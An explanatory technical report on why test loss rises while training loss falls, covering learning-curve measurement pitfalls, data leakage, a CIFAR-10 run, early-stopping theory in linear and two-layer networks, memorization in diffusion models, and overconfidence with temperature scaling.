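# Rising test loss with falling training loss: overfitting, early stopping and how to read learning curves

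## What training and test curves measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the function's outputs come closer to the right answers on a collection of examples. A learning curve plots the average error, or loss, against training time. It usually has one line for the training loss, measured on the examples used to adjust the weights, and another for the test loss, measured on examples kept out of training. Both fall at first, but later the test loss often rises while the training loss keeps falling, which is usually called overfitting.

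People also use "overfitting" for patterns that look similar on a plot but mean something else. Some apparent overfitting comes from how software computes the training and test curves.

### Gradient training, epochs and checkpoints

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes, compares the loss to the height of a landscape in the dark. Someone puts a ball on the ground, lets it roll a little, stops it, and lets it roll again. The gradient is the list of numbers that gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and one step of gradient descent moves every weight downhill:

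new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. If η is small enough, the loss falls at every step, though it may settle at a local minimum instead of the global minimum.

Computing the slope over all the training examples at every step takes a lot of computation, so each step usually uses a small random batch. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. With 45,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch takes 352 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, often at the end of an epoch. The weights differ at each point on a learning curve, so strictly speaking each point measures a different network. An earlier network can be recovered only if its checkpoint was saved.

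### Loss and accuracy

For predictions of a number, the common loss is squared error. With N examples, right answers yᵢ and predictions f(xᵢ), it is

L = (1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

(The ½ only tidies the derivative, and many authors leave it out.)

For sorting things into classes, the network gives each class a raw score, or logit, s. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The usual loss is then cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

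L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ(correct class)

The cross-entropy loss on an example is 0.11 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log 10, about 2.30.

Accuracy is a task metric that measures the share of examples for which the class with the highest predicted probability is correct. It is easier to explain than cross-entropy but can mislead. Hanada gives the example of a cancer test on data in which 99% of the samples are healthy, where a classifier that always predicts "no cancer" reaches 99% accuracy. Accuracy also ignores the network's confidence. A wrong answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with 99.9% confidence, though their cross-entropies are far apart.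 Loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same, most often because the network becomes overconfident.

### Three sets of examples

Training loss is the average loss on the examples used to update the weights. Validation loss is the average loss on held-out examples used to make choices, such as how many layers the network should have or when to stop training. Test loss is the average loss on examples used for neither purpose.

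The textbook Deep Learning with Python, in its chapter *Fundamentals of ML*, explains why developers need a test set as well as training and validation sets. Each time a developer adjusts a setting because of a validation result, a little information about the validation examples leaks into the network. One adjustment does no harm, but after many, the validation result is too good, even though the network never trained on those examples. Only an untouched test set can show by how much. Much of the literature distinguishes validation and test sets less strictly. *Forget Me Not*, a 2025 paper on overfitting, uses the two terms interchangeably, and many published "test" curves are validation curves by the definitions here.

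Even a clean test loss is only an estimate of what statisticians call the risk, the expected loss over all possible examples. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) define the generalization gap as the absolute difference between the risk and the average loss on the training set. Nobody can compute the risk, so practitioners use test loss minus training loss at the same point in training, which is what "generalization gap" means in the rest of this report. Bandeira and colleagues warn that treating this measured gap as the true one can obscure noise in the test set, repeated use of it, and differences between the test data and data the network will see later.

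### Three pictures called overfitting

The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss at one checkpoint. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, give the common rule that a network overfits when this gap is much greater than zero, but they note that the literature has no clear guideline for how large a gap is too large. A gap alone is a poor reason to reject a network. A network with a training loss of 0.1 and a test loss of 0.5 has a gap of 0.4, yet it performs better on new examples than a network with no gap and a loss of 0.9 on both.

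The gap between test and training loss can widen while test loss is still falling, because training loss is falling faster. If training loss drops by 0.14 over several epochs and test loss drops by 0.08, the gap grows by 0.06. The network has still become better on new examples, and stopping training when the gap began to widen would have forgone that improvement.

Late-training divergence means that test loss rises while training loss keeps falling, not that the run becomes numerically unstable. The gap between the two losses also widens, but measuring it can't replace checking the direction of the test curve, which shows directly whether held-out loss is getting worse. Google describes this pattern in its machine-learning course as a strong sign of overfitting.

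### A small network on CIFAR-10

One short training run shows all of this. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) trained a network with six convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten equally common classes such as cat, ship and truck. They held back 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and trained for ten epochs, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. The gap column below is validation loss minus training loss.

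| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.806 | 1.500 | −0.306 | 44.01% |
| 1 | 1.276 | 1.180 | −0.096 | 56.88% |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.939 | −0.051 | 66.94% |
| 3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 | 70.79% |
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.109 | 73.67% |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.814 | 0.282 | 73.40% |
| 6 | 0.405 | 0.773 | 0.368 | 74.77% |
| 7 | 0.299 | 0.866 | 0.567 | 74.45% |
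| 8 | 0.225 | 0.949 | 0.724 | 74.31% |
| 9 | 0.160 | 1.126 | 0.966 | 73.60% |

The gap between training and validation loss more than doubles from epoch 3 to epoch 4, even though the network is still improving on every measure. Validation loss is lowest at epochs 4 and 6, where the values differ by less than 0.002. It rises at epoch 5, so a rule that stops at the first bad epoch would end training before the second low. After epoch 6, validation loss rises every epoch while training loss keeps falling.

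How much the network worsens depends on the metric. Validation loss rises 46% from its minimum at epoch 4 to the end of training at epoch 9, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the network gives to the correct class of a validation image falls from 0.46 to 0.32. Accuracy falls only from 74.77% at epoch 6 to 73.60% at epoch 9, a difference of about 58 images out of 5,000, and ends nearly where it was at epoch 4. Erkek and colleagues attribute the difference between loss and accuracy to excessive confidence in wrong predictions, and recommend stopping near the best validation region. They caution that this is one configuration and one validation split, and suggest repeating the experiment over several random seeds.

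The run also helps explain a disagreement about how common late-training divergence is. *Deep Learning with Python* calls it "universal" that validation performance peaks and then gets worse, for any model and any data set. *Forget Me Not* (2025) describes overfitting in the traditional sense as absent when modern networks train on standard data sets without label noise. The textbook's claim is too strong, because the same chapter includes a simple classifier of handwritten digits whose validation loss settles at 0.26, and the suggested remedy is a bigger network. But part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Forget Me Not* defines overfitting by test accuracy, and someone who watched only the accuracy column above could easily miss what happened to the loss.

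### Errors in the curves themselves

Errors in measuring training loss distort the gap between the two curves but do not change the direction of the held-out curve. Errors in measuring held-out loss are worse, because they can create a false rise in that loss or hide a real one.

In epochs 0 to 2 of the table, validation loss is lower than training loss, so the network seems to do better on images it has never trained on. The software library Keras displays training loss as the average over all the batches of an epoch, during which the weights keep changing. It computes validation loss with the weights as they stand at the end of the epoch. The training figure is therefore about half an epoch out of date, and *Training Loss > Validation Loss?*, a short online primer, recommends shifting the training curve half an epoch to the left. If the table follows the same convention, averaging neighbouring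 training losses gives a rough correction. Training loss at the end of epoch 2 becomes about 0.90 instead of 0.99, which is below the validation loss of 0.94, and at epoch 1 it also falls below validation loss. The cleaner method is to compute the training loss again at each checkpoint, with the weights fixed.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has a similar effect because the training loss is computed with those parts off and the validation loss with the whole network. Keras adds penalties on large weights to the training loss but not to the validation loss. Augmentation, which crops, flips or recolours the training images at random, makes the training examples harder than the validation ones. All of these raise the training curve and make the gap look smaller than it is. They probably do not explain the early epochs of the CIFAR-10 run, which used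 neither augmentation nor strong regularization (measures against overfitting).

The simplest problem with held-out data is having too little of it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 percentage points for an accuracy of 90% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The same calculation for 75% on 5,000 images gives ±1.2 points, which is as large as the entire drop in accuracy between epochs 6 and 9. The uncertainty of the difference may well be smaller because both checkpoints were tested on the same images, but the drop is weak evidence on its own. The long rise in validation loss is much harder to attribute to chance. *Deep Learning with Python* suggests shuffling the data, splitting it again and retraining. If the results vary a lot between splits, the validation set is too small.

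A held-out set can also come from a different distribution than the training set. When asked to set aside a fraction of the data for validation, Keras takes the last part of the file without shuffling. If the file lists the digits in order, the network trains on 0 to 7 and is validated only on 8s and 9s. Training then pushes the predicted probability of the two missing classes towards zero, so validation loss climbs almost from the start. The plot looks like severe overfitting, but the cause is the order of the data. Shuffling before the split fixes this, except when the task is to predict the future from the past. In that case, a shuffled split lets the network train on data from after the moment it has to predict, which makes the held-out loss misleadingly low.

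Duplicates shared between the training and test sets usually hide divergence between the two loss curves. A test image with a copy in the training set is effectively a training example, so its loss falls along with the training loss. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images had duplicates, nearly all in the training set and most of them near-duplicates. A 110-layer network made no errors on the test images with a copy in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set. By a stricter standard, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* put the share of CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates at about 8%.

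The CIFAR-10 log can be used to estimate roughly how much these duplicates matter, assuming that duplicates have the training loss in the table and all other images have the validation loss. Between epochs 4 and 9, the training loss falls by 0.50 and the validation loss rises by 0.35. If 3.25% of the held-out images were duplicates, the measured loss would still rise by 0.33. At about 41% it would not change, and above that it would fall even as the network got worse on new images.

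*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 widely used time-series data sets, found test series identical to training series in 17 of them. In one, PowerCons, these copies made up 37% of the test set. For the images of discarded data-centre hardware in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a random split leaves 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, and keeping each group of similar images on one side of the split reduces this to zero. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test splits of every data set it covered. It also found cases where the copies had different labels and measured performance fell. Such copies could raise test loss, because the network learns one label and is scored against the other.

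### Common misreadings

Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli collected their students' mistakes from homework and exams in machine-learning courses. They list the mistakes in rough order of frequency but give no counts, so the list doesn't show exactly how common each one is. The first entry is the belief that a training loss of zero means overfitting, which the training curve alone cannot show. Other students took an unstable or constant validation loss as proof of overfitting, or a validation loss below the training loss. The latter occurs in the first three epochs of the CIFAR-10 run and has an ordinary explanation.

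One student concluded that a model was overfitting because its training and validation losses differed by 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 run, the gap passes 0.5 at epoch 7, three epochs after the lowest validation loss, but the same gap on another task with another loss could be no evidence of overfitting. Some students believed that having 10,000 examples, or using a network already trained on a large image collection, made overfitting impossible. The statement "My model overfits from the start of training" is also on the list, but it is less clearly a mistake. Deep Learning with Python shows a digit classifier with three layers of 2,048 units that does roughly this, and treats it as a sign that the network is too large.

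The students also mistook bugs for overfitting. A network may fail on new photographs because they skipped a preprocessing step applied to the training images. When both losses stay high, the cause may be too little training or a loss function that does not suit the task. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli also describe students who train a network on a standard set of handwritten digits, draw their own digits in painting software, and find that the network fails to recognize them. They class this as a failure to generalize to a different distribution, separate from overfitting, and stopping training at a different epoch is unlikely to fix it. One proposed remedy was changing the split between training and validation data from 80/20 to 70/30, which leaves fewer training examples.

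## How training fits signal first and noise later

According to the oldest explanation of why test loss rises late in training while training loss keeps falling, gradient descent fits patterns that hold for new examples faster than it fits noise in the training examples. A few lines of algebra show this for linear regression. Deep networks have no equally exact formula, but experiments and approximate theory have found that several kinds of network learn in a similar order, along with some behaviour that linear regression lacks.

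### The rise in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the observed values equal such a sum plus random noise with variance σ². Training starts with all weights at zero and uses gradient descent with extremely small steps, an idealization called gradient flow. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Inputs usually vary together, so a change to one weight affects what the others should be. Rotating the axes removes this difficulty. Along the new axes, the principal components, the training inputs are uncorrelated, and the weight in each direction learns independently of the rest. Let λ be the variance of the inputs in one direction, β the true weight (or coefficient) there, and n the number of examples. If b̂ is the weight that fits the training data best, gradient flow gives

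b(t) = (1 − exp(−λt)) b̂

The learned weight moves steadily from zero to b̂, faster in directions where the inputs vary more. The endpoint b̂ differs from the true weight β because it also fits the noise in the n training examples, which gives it a random error with variance σ²/(nλ).

Subtracting β from b(t), squaring, and averaging over the noise gives the expected squared error of the weight. Multiplying by λ turns this into an error in the predictions, provided that the test inputs have the same second-moment matrix as the training inputs, meaning the same variances and correlations. The result for one direction is

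excess test error = λβ² exp(−2λt) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−λt))²

"Excess" means the error above σ², the noise in the test answers, which no model can predict. The total excess error is the sum over all directions. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the same expression, without the factor of λ, for the error of the weights.

The first term is signal that the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise that it has fitted. At t = 0 the first term is already falling, while the second starts out flat, so any direction with some signal in it improves at first. Setting the derivative to zero shows when the error in that direction turns upward:

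t* = ln(1 + nλβ²/σ²) / λ

More examples or less noise delay the time t* at which test loss starts to rise, but only logarithmically. In a direction without signal, t* is zero, so any training in that direction raises test loss.

The training loss has no such turning point, because in each direction the part of the training answers that the model has not yet fitted shrinks by the factor exp(−λt), whether it is signal or noise.

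### A worked example

Suppose there are 101 directions and σ²/n = 0.01. One direction carries all the signal, with λ = 1 and β = 1. The other 100 have λ = 0.01 and β = 0, so they contain only noise. The excess test error depends only on these values, but the training loss also depends on n, which is 200 here, so σ² = 2. All losses are mean squared errors without the factor ½, averaged over the noise.

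| Time t | Unlearned signal | Fitted noise | Excess test error | Test loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 | 0.1353 | 0.0041 | 0.1394 | 2.139 | 2.107 |
| 3.7 | 0.0006 | 0.0108 | 0.0114 | 2.011 | 1.919 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0191 | 0.0191 | 2.019 | 1.809 |
| 50 | 0.0000 | 0.1648 | 0.1648 | 2.165 | 1.358 |
| 100 | 0.0000 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 | 2.410 | 1.125 |
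| 300 | 0.0000 | 0.9129 | 0.9129 | 2.913 | 0.992 |
| no limit | 0.0000 | 1.0100 | 1.0100 | 3.010 | 0.990 |

The excess error falls from 1 to about 0.011 near t = 3.7 and then climbs to 1.01. The fully trained model is slightly worse than the untrained one, which predicts zero for everything. As in the CIFAR-10 run, the gap between training and test loss opens before test loss starts to rise, and it is already 0.09 when test loss is at its lowest.

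Almost all of the rise in error comes from the 100 noise directions. In the signal direction alone, the error would reach its minimum of 0.0099 at t = ln 101, about 4.6, and then rise only to 0.0100. The best overall stopping time, 3.7, is a compromise between 4.6 for the signal direction and zero for the noise directions.

The test loss falls for about four units of time and then rises for hundreds, because λ is 100 times smaller in the noise directions. This makes the start of the rise hard to see. Between t = 3.7 and t = 10, the excess error grows by two thirds, but the test loss, which includes the unpredictable noise, grows by only 0.4%, an increase that could easily go undetected with a small validation set.

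With four times as many examples and everything else the same, the lowest excess error drops to about 0.003, near t = 4.5, and the final value drops to 0.25. More data makes the rise much smaller but hardly delays it, because how fast the model fits the noise depends on λ.

The model fits the signal first here because the signal lies in the direction where the inputs vary most. The algebra doesn't guarantee this order. If the signal instead lay in a direction with λ = 0.01 and β = 10, and the 100 noise directions had λ = 1, the starting error would still be 1, but the model would fit the noise first. Excess error would rise to about 1.9 near t = 4.7, then fall to 1.01 as the model fit the signal. Training loss would still fall throughout.

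### Early stopping and ridge regression

Early stopping resembles an older remedy, ridge regression, which runs the fit to completion but adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression multiplies the best-fitting weight b̂ in each direction by λ/(λ + penalty), while early stopping multiplies it by 1 − exp(−λt). Both shrink the weights most in directions where the inputs vary least. Ali and colleagues note that early stopping has been used for neural networks since at least 1989, and that applied mathematicians described the same idea in 1974.

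Ali and colleagues proved that the error of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t. The bound holds for any true weights, any training inputs and any t. It applies to errors in the weights and to errors in predictions at the training inputs, and the prediction errors equal the excess test error above because of the assumption about second moments. For new inputs with different variances, they proved the bound only as an average over random true weights. If the true weights have no preferred direction and each method uses its best setting, the error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the lowest errors of the two methods differed by only 0.4%.

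The bound of 1.69 only limits how much worse early stopping can be than ridge regression. In the worked example, early stopping is much better, with an excess error of 0.011 compared with about 0.025 for the best ridge penalty. The same paper helps explain why by showing that stopping at time t gives exactly the solution of a penalized problem in which the penalty for each direction is λ/(exp(λt) − 1). At t = 3.7, this penalty is 0.025 for the signal direction and 0.27 for the noise directions, while ridge regression with a penalty of 1/3.7 applies 0.27 to all of them. The uneven penalty helps when the signal is in the high-variance directions and can hurt when it is not.

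### When there are about as many weights as examples

The assumption that test inputs vary in the same way as training inputs fails when the number of weights is close to the number of examples. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) solved this case for linear networks in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. They let both numbers grow without limit while keeping α, the number of examples per weight, fixed. Their inputs have the same true variance in every direction, so differences between the λs come only from random sampling.

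By chance, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, so the data barely constrain the weight there. Test inputs vary as much in those directions as in any other, so an error in the weight adds to the test loss in full instead of being multiplied by the small training variance λ. The fitted noise in a direction is therefore proportional to σ²/λ, whereas the earlier derivation gave σ²/n in every direction.

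The number of small λs depends on α. In the paper's units, the nonzero λs lie between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)². With two examples per weight, the smallest is about 0.17. With two weights per example, half of the λs are exactly zero and the rest start at about 0.09. The weights never change along directions with λ = 0, so those directions contribute no fitted noise. With equal numbers of weights and examples (α = 1), the range extends down to zero, and many directions have tiny but nonzero λ. If training continues long enough, test error then grows without limit. The late rise in test error, which Advani and colleagues call overtraining, is therefore worst at α = 1, and making the network smaller or larger reduces it.

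Early stopping works well because the most harmful directions are also the slowest to learn. For a single direction, the best stopping time has the same form as t* above. No one time is best for all directions, but in an example with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, early stopping came within 3% of the performance of ridge regression with the best possible penalty. When the noise, weights and inputs are Gaussian, no method can beat ridge regression with that penalty.

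This near-optimal result requires small initial weights. A weight in a direction with λ = 0 keeps its random starting value, so a large starting value adds error that training cannot remove.

Advani and colleagues also simulated nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, training only the output weights. A "teacher" network with 30 hidden units produced 300 noisy examples, and "student" networks with between 1 and 16,326 hidden units learned from them. Overtraining peaked near 300 hidden units, where the number of trained weights equals the number of examples. When training stopped at the best moment for each student, the largest was the most accurate, but after very long training, the best student had only about 60 hidden units. A test on real images of handwritten 7s and 9s showed a weaker peak, probably because limited computing power restricted training time and network size.

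### Networks that memorize random labels

The linear models above fit noise by construction. In 2016 it was less obvious that the deep networks then used for image recognition would too, since many researchers credited the networks' good test results to their architecture or to regularization.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. A network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. The same network reached 85.75% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. Neither run used regularization. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million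 training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Networks also fit labels attached to images of random pixels.

Size, architecture and training method were the same for true and random labels, so they alone cannot explain why the network generalized only with true labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label. Their final test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, which suggests that they learned the remaining pattern and also memorized the noise. These results are from the end of training, so they don't show which the networks learned first.

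Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. The researchers conjecture that the easy examples follow simple patterns, which the network reliably learns within the first epoch.

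In one set of experiments, networks took longer to reach 100% training accuracy on larger data sets, and the increase was much greater when the inputs contained noise. A new real image often follows a pattern that the network has already learned, but the network has to memorize each new random image separately.

Arpit and colleagues also counted the images whose predicted class would change if the pixels were altered slightly. Networks trained on noise had many more of these images, a sign of more complicated boundaries between the classes. With suitable settings, dropout made noise harder to fit and did not harm performance on real data.

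Advani and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks memorize noisy labels so easily. In their linear model, the time needed to reach a given low training error grows only logarithmically with the noise variance.

Together, these experiments showed that networks can memorize noise and gave good evidence that they tend to learn shared patterns first. They are weaker evidence about what causes any particular rise in test loss, because random labels are an extreme case. On a data set with few labelling errors, such as the one in the CIFAR-10 run above, cross-entropy may rise largely because the logits grow.

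### Learning and unlearning in a two-layer network

In linear regression, a model keeps the signal it has learned as it goes on to fit noise. Theory for two-layer networks suggests that a network can also lose what it has learned.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a network with m hidden units. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network multiplies each unit's output by an output weight and averages the results. The inputs are random, and the target depends only on the input's component along one direction, plus noise. To predict well, the hidden units have to line up with that direction, which is called the "feature" here. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

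If the output weights start at a moderate size that doesn't depend on m, training goes through three regimes:

- **Feature learning, at times t of order 1.** The hidden units line up with the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together, with a negligible gap between them.
- **A long stretch with little change, for t between 1 and m.** Training error falls slowly. Test error stays about the same, though it may move up and down slightly, and the output weights grow.
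- **Overfitting, from t of order m.** Training error goes to zero as the network fits the noise, and test error rises. The hidden units lose their alignment with the relevant direction, which shrinks to order 1/√m.

The final test error matches that of a kernel method, a model whose features do not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this loss of alignment "feature unlearning".

The delay comes from the output weights. A 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett implies that a network of this kind can fit pure noise only if its output weights are large enough on average, in this case of order √m. Weights that start at a moderate size take a long time to grow that much. The rest of the network adjusts quickly to the current size of the output weights, so their slow growth determines when overfitting begins. If the output weights start at order √m, the network skips some or all of the feature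 learning and generalizes worse.

The prediction error on each example is a complicated random function of all the weights. Montanari and Urbani approximate these functions with Gaussian processes that have the same means and covariances. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. They then let the number of examples and inputs go to infinity, and after that consider large m. The resulting equations are exact for the Gaussian version in that limit, though parts of the large-m analysis rely on numerical solutions. Training runs with real two-layer networks and ordinary stochastic gradient descent matched the predicted curves well.

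Without the Gaussian approximation, they proved only that the gap between test and training error stays small as long as t is much smaller than m^(1/4). This confirms that overfitting starts later as the network grows, but for a network with 10,000 hidden units m^(1/4) is only 10. Even with the approximation, they could not determine the exact timing of the last regime from their numerical solutions. The theory does not cover deep networks. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) examines whether unlearning also occurs under stochastic gradient descent with discrete steps, and derives a system for very wide networks that again has fast and slow variables.

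According to Montanari and Urbani, larger networks start to overfit later when the ratio of examples to weights is fixed, which means the larger network also has more data. This does not imply that enlarging a network on the same data set delays overfitting.

### Memorization in diffusion models

The effect of dataset size is clearest in image diffusion models. The network is trained to predict the random noise added to training images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Memorization is a more serious problem here than in a classifier, because a diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss would only reproduce its training images.

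Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images, scored their quality, and counted copies. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

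The model began producing good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images n. It began copying training images after about 300n steps, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. Between those two times, it produced good images that were not copies. By these figures, that window exists only above about 330 training images and widens steadily as n grows.

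The loss curves depended on n in the same way. Training and test loss were almost indistinguishable at first, and then test loss rose while training loss kept falling. This split came at a time proportional to n, somewhat before the first copies appeared. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simplified network with a fixed random first layer. Training this network is a linear problem, so it again learns each direction at a speed set by that direction's λ. The λs that matter form two groups. The large ones do not depend on n, and learning in those directions produces the general shape of the data. Learning in the directions with small λs causes memorization, and these λs shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n when there are many more weights than examples. In the worked example above, λ in the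 noise directions stayed at 0.01 however much data there was, so extra data made the rise in test loss smaller without delaying it much. In this model, extra data both makes the rise smaller and delays it.

Two other groups confirmed the linear dependence on CIFAR-10. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) defined memorization as starting when the gap between validation and training loss passes a fixed threshold. They found that the training time needed to reach this point grows approximately in proportion to the number of examples, and they suggest measuring it on small data sets and extrapolating to choose a stopping time for a large one. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) found the same proportionality for data sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images.

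The groups disagree about the role of repetition. With a fixed batch size, each image comes up less often as the data set grows, which could explain the delay on its own. Bonnaire and colleagues reject this explanation because the delay was still proportional to n when every step used all the images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also reports that batch size does not affect the number of steps before memorization. But when Marion and Wu varied the batch size from 16 to 128, memorization began in proportionally fewer steps with larger batches, after about the same number of passes through the data, as one would expect if repetition mattered. Marion and Wu used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, while Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum in their main experiments. The choice of optimizer may account for some of the difference,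 but neither study isolates its effect.

Larger networks memorized sooner in both studies when the data set stayed the same. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width of their networks and found that the time to memorization was proportional to the number of training images divided by the width. This is compatible with Montanari and Urbani's seemingly opposite result because the number of weights in these diffusion models grew with the square of the width. If the number of images grows in proportion to the number of weights, the ratio of images to width also grows with the width, so the larger network memorizes later. The evidence for this scaling comes from only three widths, with 1 to 16 million weights.

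Marion and Wu argue that the linear dependence largely explains why large diffusion models do not memorize, since they would have to train for an impractically long time to do so. This may be true of most training images but not all. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which widely used image generators, including Stable Diffusion, reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data.

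Marion and Wu found that a rising test loss in these models signals memorization but correlates poorly with how good the images look. The usual quality scores, which compare the generated images as a group with a reference set, did not reveal memorization. They gave nearly the same result for the training and test images even as the model began to produce copies. Choosing a checkpoint by either measure alone can therefore give a model that copies its training images or one whose images are worse than they could have been.

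## Why test loss can rise while accuracy holds

In the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, validation loss rose by 46% between epochs 4 and 9 while accuracy barely changed. Overconfidence is a likelier explanation than noise fitting alone, because training keeps raising confidence after most of the predicted classes have settled. A classifier that had learned false patterns would normally get more images wrong.

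### How growing logits raise the loss

The highest logit determines the predicted class, so doubling all the logits doesn't change any prediction, but it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. In a two-class problem, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and logits of 4 and 0 give it 0.98.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits alone lowers the cross-entropy training loss further, and the loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely large logits. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, point out that the same scaling raises confidence on new examples, where some of the predictions are wrong. The loss on a confident mistake is roughly the difference between the logits of the predicted and correct classes, which has no upper limit, while a correct prediction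 with a loss of 0.02 can improve by at most 0.02.

Suppose a network classifies 90% of test cases correctly, whichever of two classes it predicts, and the logit of the predicted class always exceeds the other by the same amount c. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−c)) on a correct case and ln(1 + exp(c)) on a wrong one, so

test loss = 0.9 ln(1 + exp(−c)) + 0.1 ln(1 + exp(c))

This equals ln(1 + exp(−c)) + 0.1c. As c grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second rises linearly. The training loss in the table assumes that the model classifies every training example correctly, with the same gap c.

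| Logit gap c | Probability of predicted class | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 90% |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 90% |

Test loss is lowest at c = ln 9, where the network gives its predictions a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. The network is underconfident at smaller gaps and overconfident at larger ones. By c = 10, test loss has tripled from this minimum, although no predicted class has changed.

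Test loss can rise even as accuracy improves. If accuracy rises to 92% by the time c reaches 10, the test loss is still 0.80. Accuracy would have to reach about 96.7% to bring the loss back to 0.325.

The network can also become overconfident before it fits every training example. If it classifies a fraction a of the training examples correctly, the gap that minimizes training loss is ln(a/(1 − a)). At 99% training accuracy, this gap is 4.6, which gives a test loss of 0.47 if test accuracy is still 90%. In this simple model, the best gap for the training data is too large for the test data as soon as training accuracy exceeds test accuracy.

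Similar arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the CIFAR-10 run. The network misclassified about 26% of the validation images at both epoch 4 and epoch 9, while the average loss rose by 0.35. If the average loss on the correctly classified images did not rise, the average loss on the misclassified ones rose by at least 1.3. In that case, the typical probability that the network gave to the correct class of a misclassified image fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, or less.

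### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. In the two-class example at c = 10, a temperature of 4.55 brings the gap back to ln 9 and the test loss back to 0.325 without changing the predictions. For the network with 92% accuracy, the best temperature lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.279. This is lower than the 90% network's best loss, although the 92% network's unscaled loss is much higher.

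The temperature has to be fitted on held-out data. If the network classifies every training example correctly, fitting on those examples would push the temperature toward zero, because dividing the logits by a smaller number makes them larger and lowers the loss.

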